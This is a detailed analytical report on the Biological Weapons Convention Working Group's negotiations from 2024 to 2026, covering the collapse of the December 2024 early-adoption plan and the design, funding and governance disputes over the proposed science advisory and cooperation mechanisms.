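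Delegates had complained a few days earlier about the cuts to the October draft. Some were frustrated that their text was gone, and the shortened section on confidence-building and transparency no longer had any paragraphs on transparency. Meyer said he had consulted the Friends of the Chair about the changes. Guthrie saw many of the Friends exchange glances and took this as a hint that the process could have been more open. The cuts may not have saved much time, since delegates used part of the Seventh Session to propose putting text back.

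The clusters were hardest on small delegations, some of which have only one person available most of the time. On 17 August, Niger had already asked whether that day's small group would meet at the same time as the plenary. Meyer replied that he could not be in two places at once and suspended the plenary. Two days later, he had five clusters working in parallel. A sponsorship programme helped with attendance by bringing 33 experts from developing countries to the session, but a lone delegate still had to choose between clusters.

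Larger missions had trouble too. On the last afternoon, Australia said it was seeing Peru's text on confidence-building for the first time and needed to consider it. Spain had been in other meetings while Pakistan's cluster discussed how to choose scientific experts, and objected to the result.

The case for closed groups is still strong, because the plenary had made so little progress without them and the Working Group would need far more than its sixty days to negotiate everything line by line in plenary. Reading the text that way does catch mistakes, however. On 18 August delegates noticed that "biannually", in an English text from 2011, could mean either twice a year or every two years, and they settled the meaning by checking the other five official languages.

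The time between a bargain in a small room and the decision in plenary seems to matter most. Delegates negotiated Ahmed's four paragraphs over four days in February, with nights in between to consult their governments, and the full meeting then accepted all four together. Australia needed much less time. Before the Ninth Session closed, it sent word that it could accept Peru's text, and Meyer turned the paragraph green. Spain's objection remained. With only five days in December, delegations will have few such pauses unless they have already seen the facilitators' proposals. Several facilitators said in August that they would keep consulting in the months before the Tenth Session.

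## Why did the plan to adopt two mechanisms collapse in December 2024?

Meyer tried to get two parts of the mandate adopted early, before he attempted a single report on everything. He wanted the Fifth Session, held from 2 to 13 December 2024, to recommend the science and cooperation mechanisms to a Special Conference in 2025, two years before the Review Conference. On the second-to-last evening, Russia objected that the group had to finish the rest of its work first. The plan failed because the group cannot recommend anything if even one state objects.

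### The case for an early harvest

Supporters called the plan an "early harvest". Bencini argued for it at the Fourth Session, according to CBW Events' *Discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2024). He reminded delegates that the 2022 conference had urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, and attributed the urgency to the pandemic. He argued that a Special Conference should adopt both mechanisms in 2025 because the 2022 conference had given each its own paragraph.

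The year 2025 was also the fiftieth anniversary of the treaty's entry into force and the centenary of the Geneva Protocol, and some delegates hoped these anniversaries would focus their governments' attention. Other delegates held what Guthrie called a "maximalist position", under which states would adopt nothing until they had agreed on everything.

The Working Group could not create the mechanisms itself. It would agree on a text, and states parties would then convene a Special Conference to adopt it. A simple majority of them can call such a conference, but by past practice it decides only by consensus. Many delegations were therefore reluctant to call one unless they already knew the result. A Special Conference would also be expensive. CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) compares it to a small Review Conference, with its own preparatory, credentials and drafting committees.

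Delegates had made more progress on the science mechanism than on the cooperation mechanism, but they could not easily adopt it alone. In CBW Events' *The closure of the Fourth Session and preparations for the Fifth* (2024), Guthrie writes that the two were formally separate but politically linked, so states were unlikely to accept one without the other. The bargaining of 2022 suggests why. Science advice had supporters in every regional group, while the demand for a cooperation body came mainly from non-aligned states, and a promise to improve cooperation had been key to consensus that year. If non-aligned states had let the science mechanism pass first, they would have lost a way to press for the cooperation mechanism.

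### What the Chair proposed

Meyer presented his plan at a retreat in Montreux on 21 and 22 November, which France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had organised to support his work. He circulated a full draft on Sunday 8 December, halfway through the session. CBW Events lists it in a catalogue of the session's documents as a 23-page paper numbered CRP.1. UNODA summarises its main terms in its yearbook:

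- The Working Group would recommend that states parties request a Special Conference.
- The conference would establish both mechanisms provisionally, and the Tenth Review Conference could adjust their rules in 2027.
- Until then, the science mechanism would only advise the Working Group on possible compliance and verification measures.

The draft also contained a decision and terms of reference for each mechanism, and terms for related bodies such as a cooperation fund.

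The provisional period seems designed to reassure governments that were unsure about the details or feared that early adoption would distract from verification. The details could be corrected in 2027, and the science mechanism could be put to work on verification. But delegates had warned in August that political disputes could hold up the renewal of any temporary mechanism. The arrangement also offered little to a government that objected to adopting anything early.

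### From the opening to the halt

On Monday 2 December, Meyer told delegates that they needed a "forcing mechanism to break the logjam once and for all". He thanked them for their positive response to his plan, but warned that a Special Conference would need substantive recommendations to discuss. CBW Events (2024) recorded that, for the rest of the week, delegates debated the scheduled topics in plenary in the mornings and worked informally in the afternoons. They discussed the cooperation mechanism on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the science mechanism on Tuesday and Thursday. Thursday's programme also included an informal session on Meyer's plan.

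Meyer introduced the new draft on Monday 9 December and told delegates that the "time for restating positions on the mechanisms is over", but several restated their positions, and many were still waiting for instructions from their capitals. Most speakers supported the cooperation mechanism and wanted to adopt it promptly, according to CBW Events' *Chair's proposal introduced in plenary and discussion of the ICA mechanism* (2024). That afternoon Meyer suspended the plenary, apparently to meet delegations one by one and find out what each could not accept.

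He continued these meetings on Tuesday while Camille Petit of France, then a vice-chair, ran the plenary. Thirteen speakers took just over an hour to discuss the science mechanism, which delegates regarded as the more mature proposal. Iran's delegation gave the clearest warning of trouble when it said "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed," in a statement quoted in CBW Events' *Discussion of the S&T mechanism and ongoing bilateral consultations* (2024).

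On Wednesday afternoon most delegates did not know what would happen next. Meyer eventually appeared with a new version of his text, gave them a short time to read it and asked for their reactions. CBW Events' *Plenary discussions of compliance and verification plus a new proposal draft* (2024) reports that he then announced small-group talks for the next morning, without saying publicly who would take part. Delegates also had few places to talk privately, because renovation had moved the session to a temporary hall.

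The small group met on Thursday morning in place of the plenary. That afternoon, delegates received three replacement paragraphs and a draft of the session's procedural report. They expected to negotiate late into the night, but the talks stopped abruptly after Russia raised a question about the 2022 mandate. The next day, Guthrie cautioned in CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) that details were still sketchy because the meeting had been closed.

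Meyer opened Friday's plenary with what Guthrie called the most furious speech he had seen in international diplomacy. He complained that nobody had anticipated the new interpretation, and predicted that after such a delay the mechanisms would "at best – be born old". He said twice that developing countries would suffer most. He ended by apologizing for having thought the devil was only in the details, when it had found its way into the room.

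Nearly forty statements followed. Many speakers expressed regret, and some asked why the objection had come so late. By tradition, delegates do not name in plenary a state that has objected in informal talks. Belgium still asked for the name, or for the objector to repeat its case, but Meyer had reached the end of his list of speakers and closed the session. According to CBW Events, Russia said afterwards that it had raised its nameplate to speak before the gavel came down.

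### Did the mandate require the group to finish first?

Russia made its argument in a closed meeting, so public accounts of it are second-hand. Russia's head of delegation did not mention the mandate dispute in his speech to the annual meeting four days later. According to Guthrie, Russia asked whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions, on the group's final report, also applied to paragraphs 18 and 19, on the two mechanisms. UNODA does not name Russia, but says the objection was to convening a Special Conference before the group had completed all its work.

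Paragraph 16, which the BWC Working Group reproduced in its draft report, gives this reading some support. Under that paragraph, the group's "conclusions and recommendations" belong in its final report. Paragraphs 18 and 19 also call for "recommendations" from the group, and if these are the same ones, the group can't issue them before that report.

Thirty-nine states set out a different interpretation in a working paper, *On a Special Conference and the ICA and S&T mechanisms* (ICA stands for international cooperation and assistance). Most of the sponsors were European, along with the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Samoa and Timor-Leste, and none were African or Latin American. CBW Events lists the joint paper as working paper 21 of the annual meeting, but the official record, the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Rapport de la Réunion des États parties de 2024* (2024),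 lists a Chinese paper under that number. The Fifth Session also had a working paper 21, so the joint paper probably belongs to that series.

The first argument for early adoption is that no paragraph of the mandate expressly ties the mechanisms to the final report or forbids the group from making recommendations earlier. The group had also already adopted reports at the First and Fourth Sessions, long before completing its work, though these were only procedural.

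Supporters could also cite the timetable. In March 2023 all states parties, including Russia, accepted an indicative schedule that reserved days for the mechanisms only in 2023 and 2024. Guthrie took this as a clear sign that they expected to settle the basic details by the end of 2024. But the schedule only covered when states would discuss the mechanisms, so the group could have finished designing them in 2024 and still held them for the final report.

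Bencini's argument based on the 2025 target has a similar weakness. The conference urged the group to complete "its work" by then, which suggests speeding up work on all seven topics rather than adopting two mechanisms before the rest. His rejection of Russia's interpretation on Friday still carries some weight, because he presided when states agreed on the wording.

The wording permits either reading. The case for early adoption seems slightly stronger, because Russia's reading depends on a link between the paragraphs that is not in the text. But a better legal argument would not have saved the plan, because the group works by consensus under paragraph 11 and Russia could have refused the recommendation without giving a legal reason.

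Russia's motives are harder to establish. In his speech to the annual meeting, *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2024) called for a legally binding protocol covering every article of the treaty. He also supported a scientific advisory committee and shared other delegations' interest in cooperation. A government with these aims might want to keep the popular mechanisms tied to a protocol, so that other states could not adopt the mechanisms and lose interest in the rest. In practice, Russia's reading tied the mechanisms to verification, the topic on which delegates had made the least progress.

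That explanation does not account for the timing, since Meyer had presented his plan in Montreux three weeks earlier. In CBW Events' *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024), Guthrie gives his personal view that Russia seemed to be using procedure to prevent substantive discussion, while Iran's position was substantive. He adds that none of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed its action. But Iran had demanded much the same sequence two days before the halt, and might have blocked the plan if Russia had not.

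### Was the text otherwise ready?

Delegates had not finished the text when the talks stopped. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and security threats* found broad support for both mechanisms in 2024, but that support did not extend to every detail. During the second week, delegates still disagreed or had questions about these points:

- **Cost-sharing:** under the draft, countries receiving cooperation projects would pay part of the cost. Some delegates feared that this would exclude poorer states.
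- **Arrears:** a state that had not paid its treaty contributions for three or more consecutive years would face extra decision-making steps, which raised the same concern.
- **The cooperation steering group:** delegates wanted a fair and transparent way to choose its members, with a balance of regions and of men and women, but had not found one that seemed free of political bias.
- **Sanctions:** Iran wanted the cooperation mechanism to address unilateral coercive measures and refused export licences. Russia repeated the point about sanctions.
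- **Scientific experts:** the draft provided for a committee of 25. Delegates had questions about how to choose them and keep them independent, and some worried that countries without suitable experts would go unheard.
- **Money:** the Friends of the Chair had only provisional cost estimates, which left out the extra staff that the Implementation Support Unit would need.

Delegates often settle such disputes on the last night of a meeting, when they have to decide what they can give up. Guthrie saw some movement towards consensus on Thursday but no certainty of reaching it. One more night might not have been enough, since delegates were still negotiating over sanctions, the selection of scientific experts and the cooperation fund in August 2026.

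### Could the supporters have called a vote?

The Working Group almost certainly could not have held a vote, because it had to decide by consensus. Even without that requirement, it had too little time for a vote, because the rules impose a 48-hour wait and the talks broke down on the evening before the session closed.

The supporters' other option was to call a Special Conference without a recommendation from the group. On Friday, the United Kingdom, speaking as a depositary and also for the United States, confirmed that one would be convened if a majority of states parties asked for it. Russia, the third depositary, did not join the statement. France said it had prepared a declaration for states to sign in support of such a request. This could have bypassed the Working Group, but Russia would have taken part in the conference too. To adopt the mechanisms over its objection, states parties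 would have had to vote. They had never done so, and most were reluctant to start because they feared losing a later vote themselves.

### What happened next

Meyer closed the Fifth Session without adopting even the procedural report that delegates had received in draft the day before. His term and the vice-chairs' terms ended that month, and nobody had volunteered to take over. Guthrie worried that without a Chair there might be no Friends of the Chair, and that diplomats might struggle to get their capitals' permission to continue the work under another title.

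The annual Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday, 16 December, also without a Chair. Before the Fifth Session began, the Eastern European and Western groups had already declined to nominate anyone, so the breakdown was not the main cause. The non-aligned group declined on the day the session closed. After informal talks, states parties appointed Yuri Sterk, Bulgaria's ambassador, solely to get a report adopted. They held no general debate and did not consider the budget.

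The meeting was over by 3.30 that afternoon. It had used about 25 of the 1,080 minutes of plenary time planned over three days, though states parties still had to pay for the room and interpreters. They did agree on dates for two Working Group sessions in 2025, which the UN needed to book rooms. They later agreed that Meyer and the vice-chairs would stay on for 2025.

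## How would the proposed science mechanism work?

Annex III of the draft report describes the science mechanism that delegates failed to adopt in December 2024, under the name Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. It would follow research relevant to the treaty, from gene editing to artificial intelligence, and advise states parties on the risks and benefits, but it would have no authority over policy. The BWC Working Group included the full design in its October 2025 draft, and delegates changed parts of it in February and August 2026.

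### Why a hybrid?

The International Science Council (2025), a non-governmental organisation whose members include national science academies, says the treaty has so far relied on ad hoc expert panels and on papers volunteered by national delegations. It recommends a standing mechanism that would give all states parties timely advice, regardless of their own scientific expertise.

States parties could have set up a small board of experts or a forum open to every country. A board with 25 members, each from a different country, would leave 164 of the 189 states parties without a member. An open forum would include every country, but well over a hundred people can hardly write a careful technical assessment in four days. They might also repeat their governments' positions, a risk France raised in August 2026 when it asked for an exchange among independent scientists.

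The hybrid that Gjorgjinski worked out before the 2022 conference includes one body of each kind. UNIDIR says the aim is to balance broad participation with substantive technical work. The drawback is a longer procedure, since most questions would pass through both bodies.

The smaller body resembles the Scientific Advisory Board of the chemical weapons treaty. That board also has 25 members, but the OPCW's Director-General appoints them and receives their advice. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such official, so the drafters gave the appointments to meetings of states parties, where a single government can object. This accounts for much of the difficulty in the negotiations.

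### The three bodies

Every state party could nominate one expert to the Review Group. In August 2026 delegates agreed that states would have 60 days to name their experts, after which the group would start work. Under the October draft, experts would serve for three years and could serve a second term. A lottery would give some of the first members only two years, so that they don't all leave together. The group would meet in Geneva for four days a year and write a broad review of its assigned topics. A state without an expert could send an observer.

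Delegates have also accepted most of a paragraph that would have the Review Group choose the mechanism's chair and two vice-chairs from its own members each year. The October draft gave that choice to the annual Meeting of States Parties.

The **Reporting Committee** would use the Review Group's review to write a report with findings and recommendations. It would have up to 25 members, whom governments would nominate and the Review Conference would appoint. They would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. CBW Events noted in August 2025 that the cooperation mechanism was therefore a poor model for choosing members, because government representatives would sit on that mechanism's small steering group. The committee would meet in Geneva twice a year for three days each time, and informally online as needed.

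The October draft left the length of the committee's terms blank. Three-year terms would match the Review Group, but the Review Conference meets only about every five years, so members' terms would end before the next conference could replace them.

Delegates have made more progress on how to replace members who leave early. In February they considered letting the member's government name a successor or having the mechanism's chair choose one. According to CBW Events, many preferred the chair, because having governments name successors made the experts look like government representatives. In August the draft also included a reserve list of up to ten experts. On the last day of that session, delegates accepted wording that would have states parties meet informally to decide on a replacement, which saves the cost of a formal meeting.

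**Temporary working groups** would each study one narrow question in depth, with no more than 15 members, some from outside the mechanism. Under the October draft, the Reporting Committee recommends a group and the chair proposes it to states parties in writing. The proposal passes unless a state objects, which diplomats call a silence procedure. The chair then repeats the procedure for the list of members. In February, delegates agreed on 60 days' notice before a new group meets, which its members can shorten if the matter is urgent. They still disagreed about the silence procedure and about whether a Review Conference or an annual meeting should create the groups. In August, they agreed on the paragraph about creating groups.

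Compulsory contributions from states parties would pay for the regular meetings of both standing bodies and for the committee members' participation. Temporary groups could also use voluntary contributions. The October draft has no similar provision for Review Group experts, so a poorer state might need a sponsor to send its expert to Geneva. Canada accepted the funding for committee members only provisionally. According to a United Nations transcript from February, Canada does not normally pay for state representatives to attend meetings, and it wanted to see the complete package before judging whether the experts would be independent. The October draft also provided for three new posts in the Implementation Support Unit. The number is open again, and one delegation first wants to know how many staff the cooperation mechanism would get.

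### Who would receive the reports, and when?

On 18 August 2026 delegates spent about half an hour discussing whether states parties would see the committee's reports every year. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, shows that this was partly due to a misunderstanding. Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets around a phrase that sent the annual reports to the Review Conference for consideration. Nobody objected, so the phrase became agreed text. South Korea, France and Panama then said they had misunderstood what they were agreeing to.

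The United Kingdom said that a mechanism for advising on emerging science would lose much of its value if it held five annual reports until one conference. Singapore and Germany also wanted yearly reporting. Russia replied that Article XII makes the Review Conference the place to consider new science, and that the experts should not have to write more reports than necessary.

Pakistan's small group found a compromise the next day. According to CBW Events, the Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. The compromise gave the United Kingdom and its supporters timely advice and kept a formal role for the Review Conference, as Russia wanted.

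The compromise may delay the committee's reports. They would go to states parties "through the Review Group". Iran had proposed a similar order so that the open body would consider the committee's work first. Germany had pointed out that this might be impossible if the committee met after the Review Group. Under the October draft, the Review Group meets within 90 days of the annual meeting, which is usually held in December, and the committee meets later in the year. Unless the Review Group can approve the committee's report in writing, states parties might have to wait until the following year to receive it.

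### Following one question through the mechanism

Suppose that the 2027 Review Conference creates the mechanism and that its bodies are working by the end of 2028. A state party then asks whether a new gene-editing technique, which can change dozens of genes in a bacterium at once, would make it easier to turn a harmless species into a weapon, and whether vaccine makers could use it. The table shows how the mechanism would handle the question under the October 2025 draft, with the later changes.

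| Stage | What happens | Could one state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theme, 2027 | The Review Conference chooses broad themes, one of which has to cover gene editing. | Yes, by refusing consensus on the themes. |
| Topic, December 2028 | States parties approve the technique as an additional topic. | Yes, if they have to approve it by consensus. |
| Review Group, early 2029 | Experts discuss the technique and adopt a broad review. | Its expert could refuse consensus on the review. |
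| Reporting Committee, 2029 | Up to 25 experts write findings and recommendations. | Only if one of its nationals is a member and refuses consensus. |
| Temporary working group, if the committee wants one | Up to 15 specialists study the technique, after 60 days' notice. | Yes, by objecting to the group or to its list of members. |
| Annual report, late 2029 or 2030 | The findings go through the Review Group to all states parties. | Possibly, if the Review Group has to approve them by consensus. |
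| Review Conference, 2032 | States parties consider the five-year compilation and decide whether to act. | It could block a decision, but the others would already have the report. |

A government that wanted to keep the technique off the agenda would have its best chance before any scientist had looked at it. Broad themes would make this harder. If the 2027 conference chose "genome engineering", for example, states could later ask about many techniques that had not been invented when the theme was chosen. A government that objected could still try to block the specific topic in 2028.

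Once states parties have the annual report, an objecting state can still block a joint decision in 2032, but it cannot stop other governments from using the findings immediately to tighten their laboratory rules or fund vaccine research.

The 2032 conference would also decide whether to renew the mechanism. In February some delegates wanted it to continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, which would have allowed a single state to prevent it from ending. The text that delegates accepted in August requires a decision to renew the mechanism, so one state could let it lapse by blocking consensus.

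### The start-up problem

In February, delegates showed support for choosing the Reporting Committee in two steps. The mechanism's chair would consult states parties and compile a list of "members-elect" from their nominations, and the Review Conference would then adopt the list as a package. This could work well in later years, but the first list would have to be ready for the conference that creates the mechanism, before the mechanism has a chair.

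The plan to let the Review Group choose the chair makes the problem worse. States parties would first need to nominate their experts. They would have 60 days to do so, but a Review Conference usually lasts three weeks. If the 2027 conference created the mechanism and everyone then followed the normal order, the Review Group could choose a chair by 2028. The chair could compile the list soon afterwards, but no Review Conference would be due to adopt it until 2032. Many delegations also want the committee's members to come from the Review Group, which is another reason to set up the larger body early.

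At the opening of the August session, Meyer warned delegates that they might have to find ways for the 2027 conference to carry out parts of the report immediately, or those parts could wait until 2032.

Guthrie thought there was a strong case for a special one-time arrangement, and the October draft already contained part of one. The president of the founding conference would help to set up the mechanism, and the conference would appoint the first chair and vice-chairs. To fill the committee, governments would still have to send in nominations before the conference opened, and somebody would need the authority to turn them into a list. At that stage, any state party could still prevent the committee from being created.

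### Should scientists need consensus?

Some delegations want the words "by consensus" in the paragraphs on how the Review Conference would choose themes and renew the mandate. The United Kingdom considers the words superfluous because the conference will follow its own rules of procedure. However, they may have some legal effect, since they could rule out a vote.

The draft also requires the experts themselves to adopt their reports by consensus. Critics say that this applies a diplomatic rule to scientific work. In February, several delegates, including Meyer, accepted that a scientific judgement differs from a political one, and some warned that rigid reporting rules could hinder the experts. Many supporters of consensus reports replied that a report could set out the experts' disagreements. The October draft takes this approach by requiring reports to include different and minority views.

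This answers only part of the criticism. If 24 members of the committee thought that the gene-editing technique made weapons easier to build and one disagreed, the report could record both opinions, which would give the dissenting member less reason to block it. But if that member refused to adopt any report that contained the majority's finding, the October draft has no procedure for publishing the report over that member's objection. The chair could be allowed to issue a report with the dissent attached if the experts tried and failed to agree. Defenders of consensus would probably resist this for fear of setting a precedent for other bodies.

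The negotiators' consensus rule has also allowed disputes largely unrelated to science to delay the science text. On 18 August Russia held back paragraphs on the chair, the Review Group's topics and the reserve list, although delegates had provisionally accepted the wording in informal talks. Russia wanted the United States to accept a paragraph on verification first, which the United States was not ready to do. By the end of the week delegates had agreed on the topics paragraph and most of the one on the chair.

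### Who gets a seat, and who may watch?

Most delegations that spoke in August wanted the text to call for fair geographical representation and gender balance among the experts. Niger wanted to change "with due reflection of" to "reflecting", because it considered the longer phrase a promise to try and wanted an actual result. Iran supported the geographical wording but preferred "equal opportunities" for men and women to "gender balance".

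The United States wanted to delete all of these references but gave no reason in the exchange on 18 August. A plausible objection is that such criteria could displace better-qualified candidates. The October draft addresses this by making expertise the basis for choosing committee members, and it also calls for geographical and gender balance.

There is also a scientific case for the geographical wording. In the United Nations transcript of 21 August, Uganda's delegate says that a country with so many disease outbreaks should have a voice when experts discuss them, and Panama points out that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities. But nobody has defined what "equitable" would mean for 25 seats. If the regional groups received seats in proportion to their membership, the non-aligned group would have about 17, the Western Group four or five, and the Eastern European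 Group three or four. Pakistan offered compromise wording that day, but Spain would not weaken "gender balance" any further, and the text remained in brackets.

A narrower dispute is over whether observers must be citizens of a state party. Meetings would be closed, and a draft rule discussed in February required this of every observer. The October draft has the same requirement for members. Australia objected that some observers would come from organisations such as the World Health Organization, and delegates asked whether the treaty should restrict whom another organisation can send. With 189 states parties, the rule would exclude few people, but it also seems to add little protection, because most observers would already need the chair's written approval. Delegates did not settle the question in February, and a rule on observers was still on Meyer's list of open paragraphs in August,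 according to the United Nations transcript.

### What if an expert hides a conflict of interest?

The draft would have experts declare anything that could affect their impartiality or appear to do so. On 18 August, Meyer repeatedly raised the case of an expert who owned shares in a biotechnology company and did not declare them. He asked whether the group should blame the expert or the government that had nominated the expert, and complained that the paragraph had no means of enforcement.

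Cuba said nobody could check the declarations. Russia said it had no national practice of this kind and that governments should be responsible for the people they nominate. It also feared that someone could block the experts' work with groundless accusations.

Canada, whose delegate has a scientific background, replied that scientists routinely declare their interests and that the purpose is not to punish anyone. The United States added that the most useful experts often have interests to declare, and that states parties can weigh their advice better if they know about those interests. Italy argued that the damage to the reputations of the expert and the nominating state would itself be a safeguard against false declarations. Guthrie, who has made such declarations as a member of advisory committees, notes that an expert who makes an inaccurate one can lose future appointments and funding.

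France wanted the text to require experts to declare any conflicts of interest before their appointment, so that states parties could reconsider a candidate. Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout their term, since a conflict can arise later. India proposed making declarations voluntary, but Panama thought this could undermine the mechanism.

Supporters also cited the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. According to Panama, its rules allow the board to ask a member with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the relevant activity. Poland's delegate, speaking from experience, said the board also invites members to report one another's possible conflicts. The delegate also reported never having seen a state abuse the rules to attack a member's impartiality. India said that experience under the chemical treaty might have raised concerns about politicisation. Neither Poland nor India gave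 details of a case, so their statements do not show whether Russia's fear is realistic.

The October draft had gone further than the paragraph Meyer criticised. It let any state party or member report a member's possible conflict of interest, and it let the chair and vice-chairs suspend or dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct. Germany said in August that delegates had since deleted language on the consequences. The United Kingdom suggested restoring a milder version, in which the chair of the relevant body would review the membership of anyone who submitted an incomplete or inaccurate declaration. This seems the best answer to Meyer's question, because the consequence would fall on the expert rather than the nominating government.

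## How would the proposed cooperation mechanism work, and who would pay for it?

Annex II of the draft report would create the cooperation mechanism, which would choose and pay for projects in peaceful biology under Article X. States parties already have an online database where they can post offers of help and requests for it, but the database has no funding and nobody is responsible for turning requests into projects. In its October 2025 draft, the BWC Working Group wants the Implementation Support Unit to make the database easier to use and asks states for "specific, timely and concrete" entries, which suggests that many current entries are too vague to act on.

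States also report little about the cooperation they provide. Since 2011, Review Conferences have encouraged them to share information on how they carry out Article X. In August 2026 an official of the unit said that very few had done so, according to a United Nations transcript.

The mechanism would add a fund, a yearly programme of projects and a group of states to choose the projects. The group would also help match offers and requests in the database.

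A separate part of the October draft recommends two networks. An education network could write free teaching materials on biological security. It would also arrange exchanges for students and teachers and a fellowship programme on science relevant to the treaty. A laboratory network would pair laboratories in different countries and offer training and advice on detecting diseases and handling dangerous materials securely. The draft names no host or budget for either network. The fellowships would have a precedent, since the support unit already runs a programme for young scientists from the Global South. CBW Events reported that the unit opened applications for the programme's fourth round in February 2026.

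### Who would choose the projects?

The table shows the main bodies under the October draft, with one later change.

| Body | Members | Main tasks | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering Group** | Up to 25 states parties | Set the application rules, assess projects, oversee the fund | Four days a year in Geneva, and online as needed |
| **Advisory Group** | All states parties | Approve the yearly programme, discuss Article X more widely | Up to one day, during the annual Meeting of States Parties |
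| **Review Conference** | All states parties | Agree on the Steering Group's members, set the fund's target, review the mechanism | About every five years |

The October draft gave the Steering Group 20 members. Meyer told delegates on 17 August 2026 that the number had risen to "up to 25" in the informal talks, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The members would be governments, and a government that had applied for money would be expected to stay out of the discussion of its own project.

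The October draft is inconsistent about how the Steering Group would make decisions. One passage requires consensus, which would let a single member block a project. Another requires only "every effort" to reach consensus, which might allow a vote if that effort failed. Delegates had not settled the question by August, because Meyer had set aside every dispute about consensus.

The mechanism would also need the Review Conference to renew its mandate. Delegates have accepted a paragraph on these reviews, but Russia said in August that it would propose changes to that paragraph in December.

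### One training project, from application to payment

Suppose that the 2027 Review Conference creates the mechanism and that a small island state later wants to train 20 laboratory technicians to diagnose dangerous infections. The course would cost $200,000. Under the October draft, the request would go through these steps:

1. **Application.** The Steering Group calls for proposals and sets the smallest and largest budgets it will consider. The island's government submits a plan with objectives, a timetable and a budget, and the support unit can advise on the design.
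2. **Checks.** The support unit asks other international organisations and funders whether they already pay for similar training. The project must also be consistent with the treaty's bans on making weapons and helping others to acquire them.
3. **Selection.** The Steering Group assesses the proposal and puts it in a draft programme with the other projects it recommends. It has to meet at least 30 days before the annual Meeting of States Parties.
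4. **Approval.** The Advisory Group approves or rejects the whole programme at the annual meeting.
5. **Agreement.** The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs signs an agreement with the island's government on practical matters such as visas for trainers and exemption from customs duties.
6. **Payment.** The island pays its own share of the cost. The support unit then releases money from the fund and monitors the project, and the island submits a final report for the database.

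Since the annual meeting usually takes place in December, a government that applied in the spring would probably wait until the following year for its money.

Because the programme would be approved as a package, a state could not strike out a single project. To block the island's course, it would have to hold up every other country's project too. This should discourage trivial objections, but if the Advisory Group works by consensus, a determined government could use the whole programme as leverage in a dispute over one recipient.

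### What would the recipient pay?

The October draft encourages the least developed countries and small island states to pay 5 per cent of a project's cost, and other recipients to pay 10 per cent. The island would contribute $10,000, half of which it could provide in kind, for example by lending a laboratory for the course. A larger middle-income country would contribute $20,000 for the same training. The draft describes these rates as a general guideline, to be adjusted to each country's means.

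Cost-sharing is meant to give recipients a stake in their projects and to reassure donors. In 2024 some delegates feared that charging recipients would exclude poorer states. The October wording only partly addresses this concern. It "encourages" recipients to contribute, but it also requires the contribution to arrive before the fund pays anything, and it has no procedure for a government that declines. In February 2026 Meyer asked an Indian diplomat, Anmol Sher Singh Bedi, to look for wording that everyone could accept. Delegates then adopted the paragraph on cost-sharing, according to CBW Events.

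The October draft also dropped the extra decision-making steps planned in 2024 for states that owe money to the treaty. Any state party could apply, but those judging the projects could consider an applicant's "financial commitment to the Convention". The Steering Group would therefore have to decide how much a debt should count against a country that may be too poor to pay it.

### Where would the rest of the money come from?

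India reminded delegates on 17 August that they had first discussed a fund based on assessed contributions, the compulsory shares that all states parties pay. To win consensus, they made the fund voluntary. Assessed contributions would still pay for the Steering Group's annual meeting and the support unit's staff, but the projects would depend on voluntary donations.

The October draft has some measures to make up for this, though none would oblige anyone to pay. Each Review Conference would set a target for the following years and hold a pledging conference. States could use the UN scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income, as a guide to their fair share.

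India argued that, after this concession, developing countries needed the fund to accept money from as many sources as possible. The October draft names UN agencies, regional organisations, foundations, universities, non-governmental organisations and companies as possible donors. By August the text also required states parties to approve such donors through a written silence procedure, so any state could stop a contribution by objecting. India called this a delicate balance and wanted to keep both the wide range of donors and the safeguard.

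The Netherlands was mainly concerned about the European Union, which is not a party to the treaty. Its delegate said that if the EU could not contribute, the Netherlands would regard the fund as "defunct from the start" and would not contribute either. It rejected a clause saying that states parties could contribute, because on its own the clause might imply that nobody else could. France suggested referring to "other donors" without listing them, and the Netherlands said it could accept that.

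The United States objected to any mention of donors other than states parties. Meyer complained that the country had previously supported the idea, and CBW Events also suggested that the objection reflected a change in national policy. On 18 August more than twenty delegations, including Ireland, Australia, Gambia, Pakistan and Colombia, spoke in favour of a wider pool of donors. Russia said it did not understand the American logic and asked for an explanation. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate replied that outside money could bring outside pressure, and that contributions from "multi-billion dollar corporations" would create "massive conflicts of interest".

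The concern is reasonable where companies are involved. A firm that sells diagnostic machines might offer to pay for training on its own equipment and leave the recipient dependent on its supplies. But the silence procedure would let the United States refuse that offer. The concern also applies much less to the EU or the World Health Organization, which the American position would also exclude. Barring only corporate donors would address the stated concern without excluding the EU, although some delegations want companies to be able to give. The United States may also want to avoid objecting openly to each unwelcome donor, but its delegate did not say so.

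On 19 August the small group on the fund proposed splitting the paragraph in two but did not reach consensus. Two days later South Africa, which led the group with Canada, reported that there was still no agreement and asked to continue consultations before December.

### Should donors have a seat in the room?

The same small group also had to address donors' access to the Steering Group. Under the October draft, a state or intergovernmental organisation would be invited to observe and speak if it gave at least 10 per cent of the fund's target. Foundations, universities, non-governmental organisations and companies would each have to give at least 20 per cent.

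The draft measured these shares against the target for the whole period between Review Conferences, while CBW Events described the threshold in February as a share of the annual target. If the target were $10 million over five years, a state would have to give $1 million under the first method, while $200,000 would be enough for one year under the second.

Supporters of observer rights thought donors would be more willing to give if they could see how the group spent their money. Critics thought the rights would give donors too much influence. By August the draft no longer had the thresholds, and delegates were considering a wider right for all states parties outside the Steering Group, or for other donors, to attend. Their objections came from different directions:

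- Russia said that admitting donors could look like "buying seats", and wanted to delete the paragraph.
- South Korea and Australia argued that opening the meetings to everyone would turn a small working body into a second Advisory Group.
- Samoa wanted access for all states parties, because small states cannot give much money or staff a permanent seat but may have projects under discussion.
- Sweden had liked the original thresholds as an incentive, but now preferred to keep the meetings to members only.

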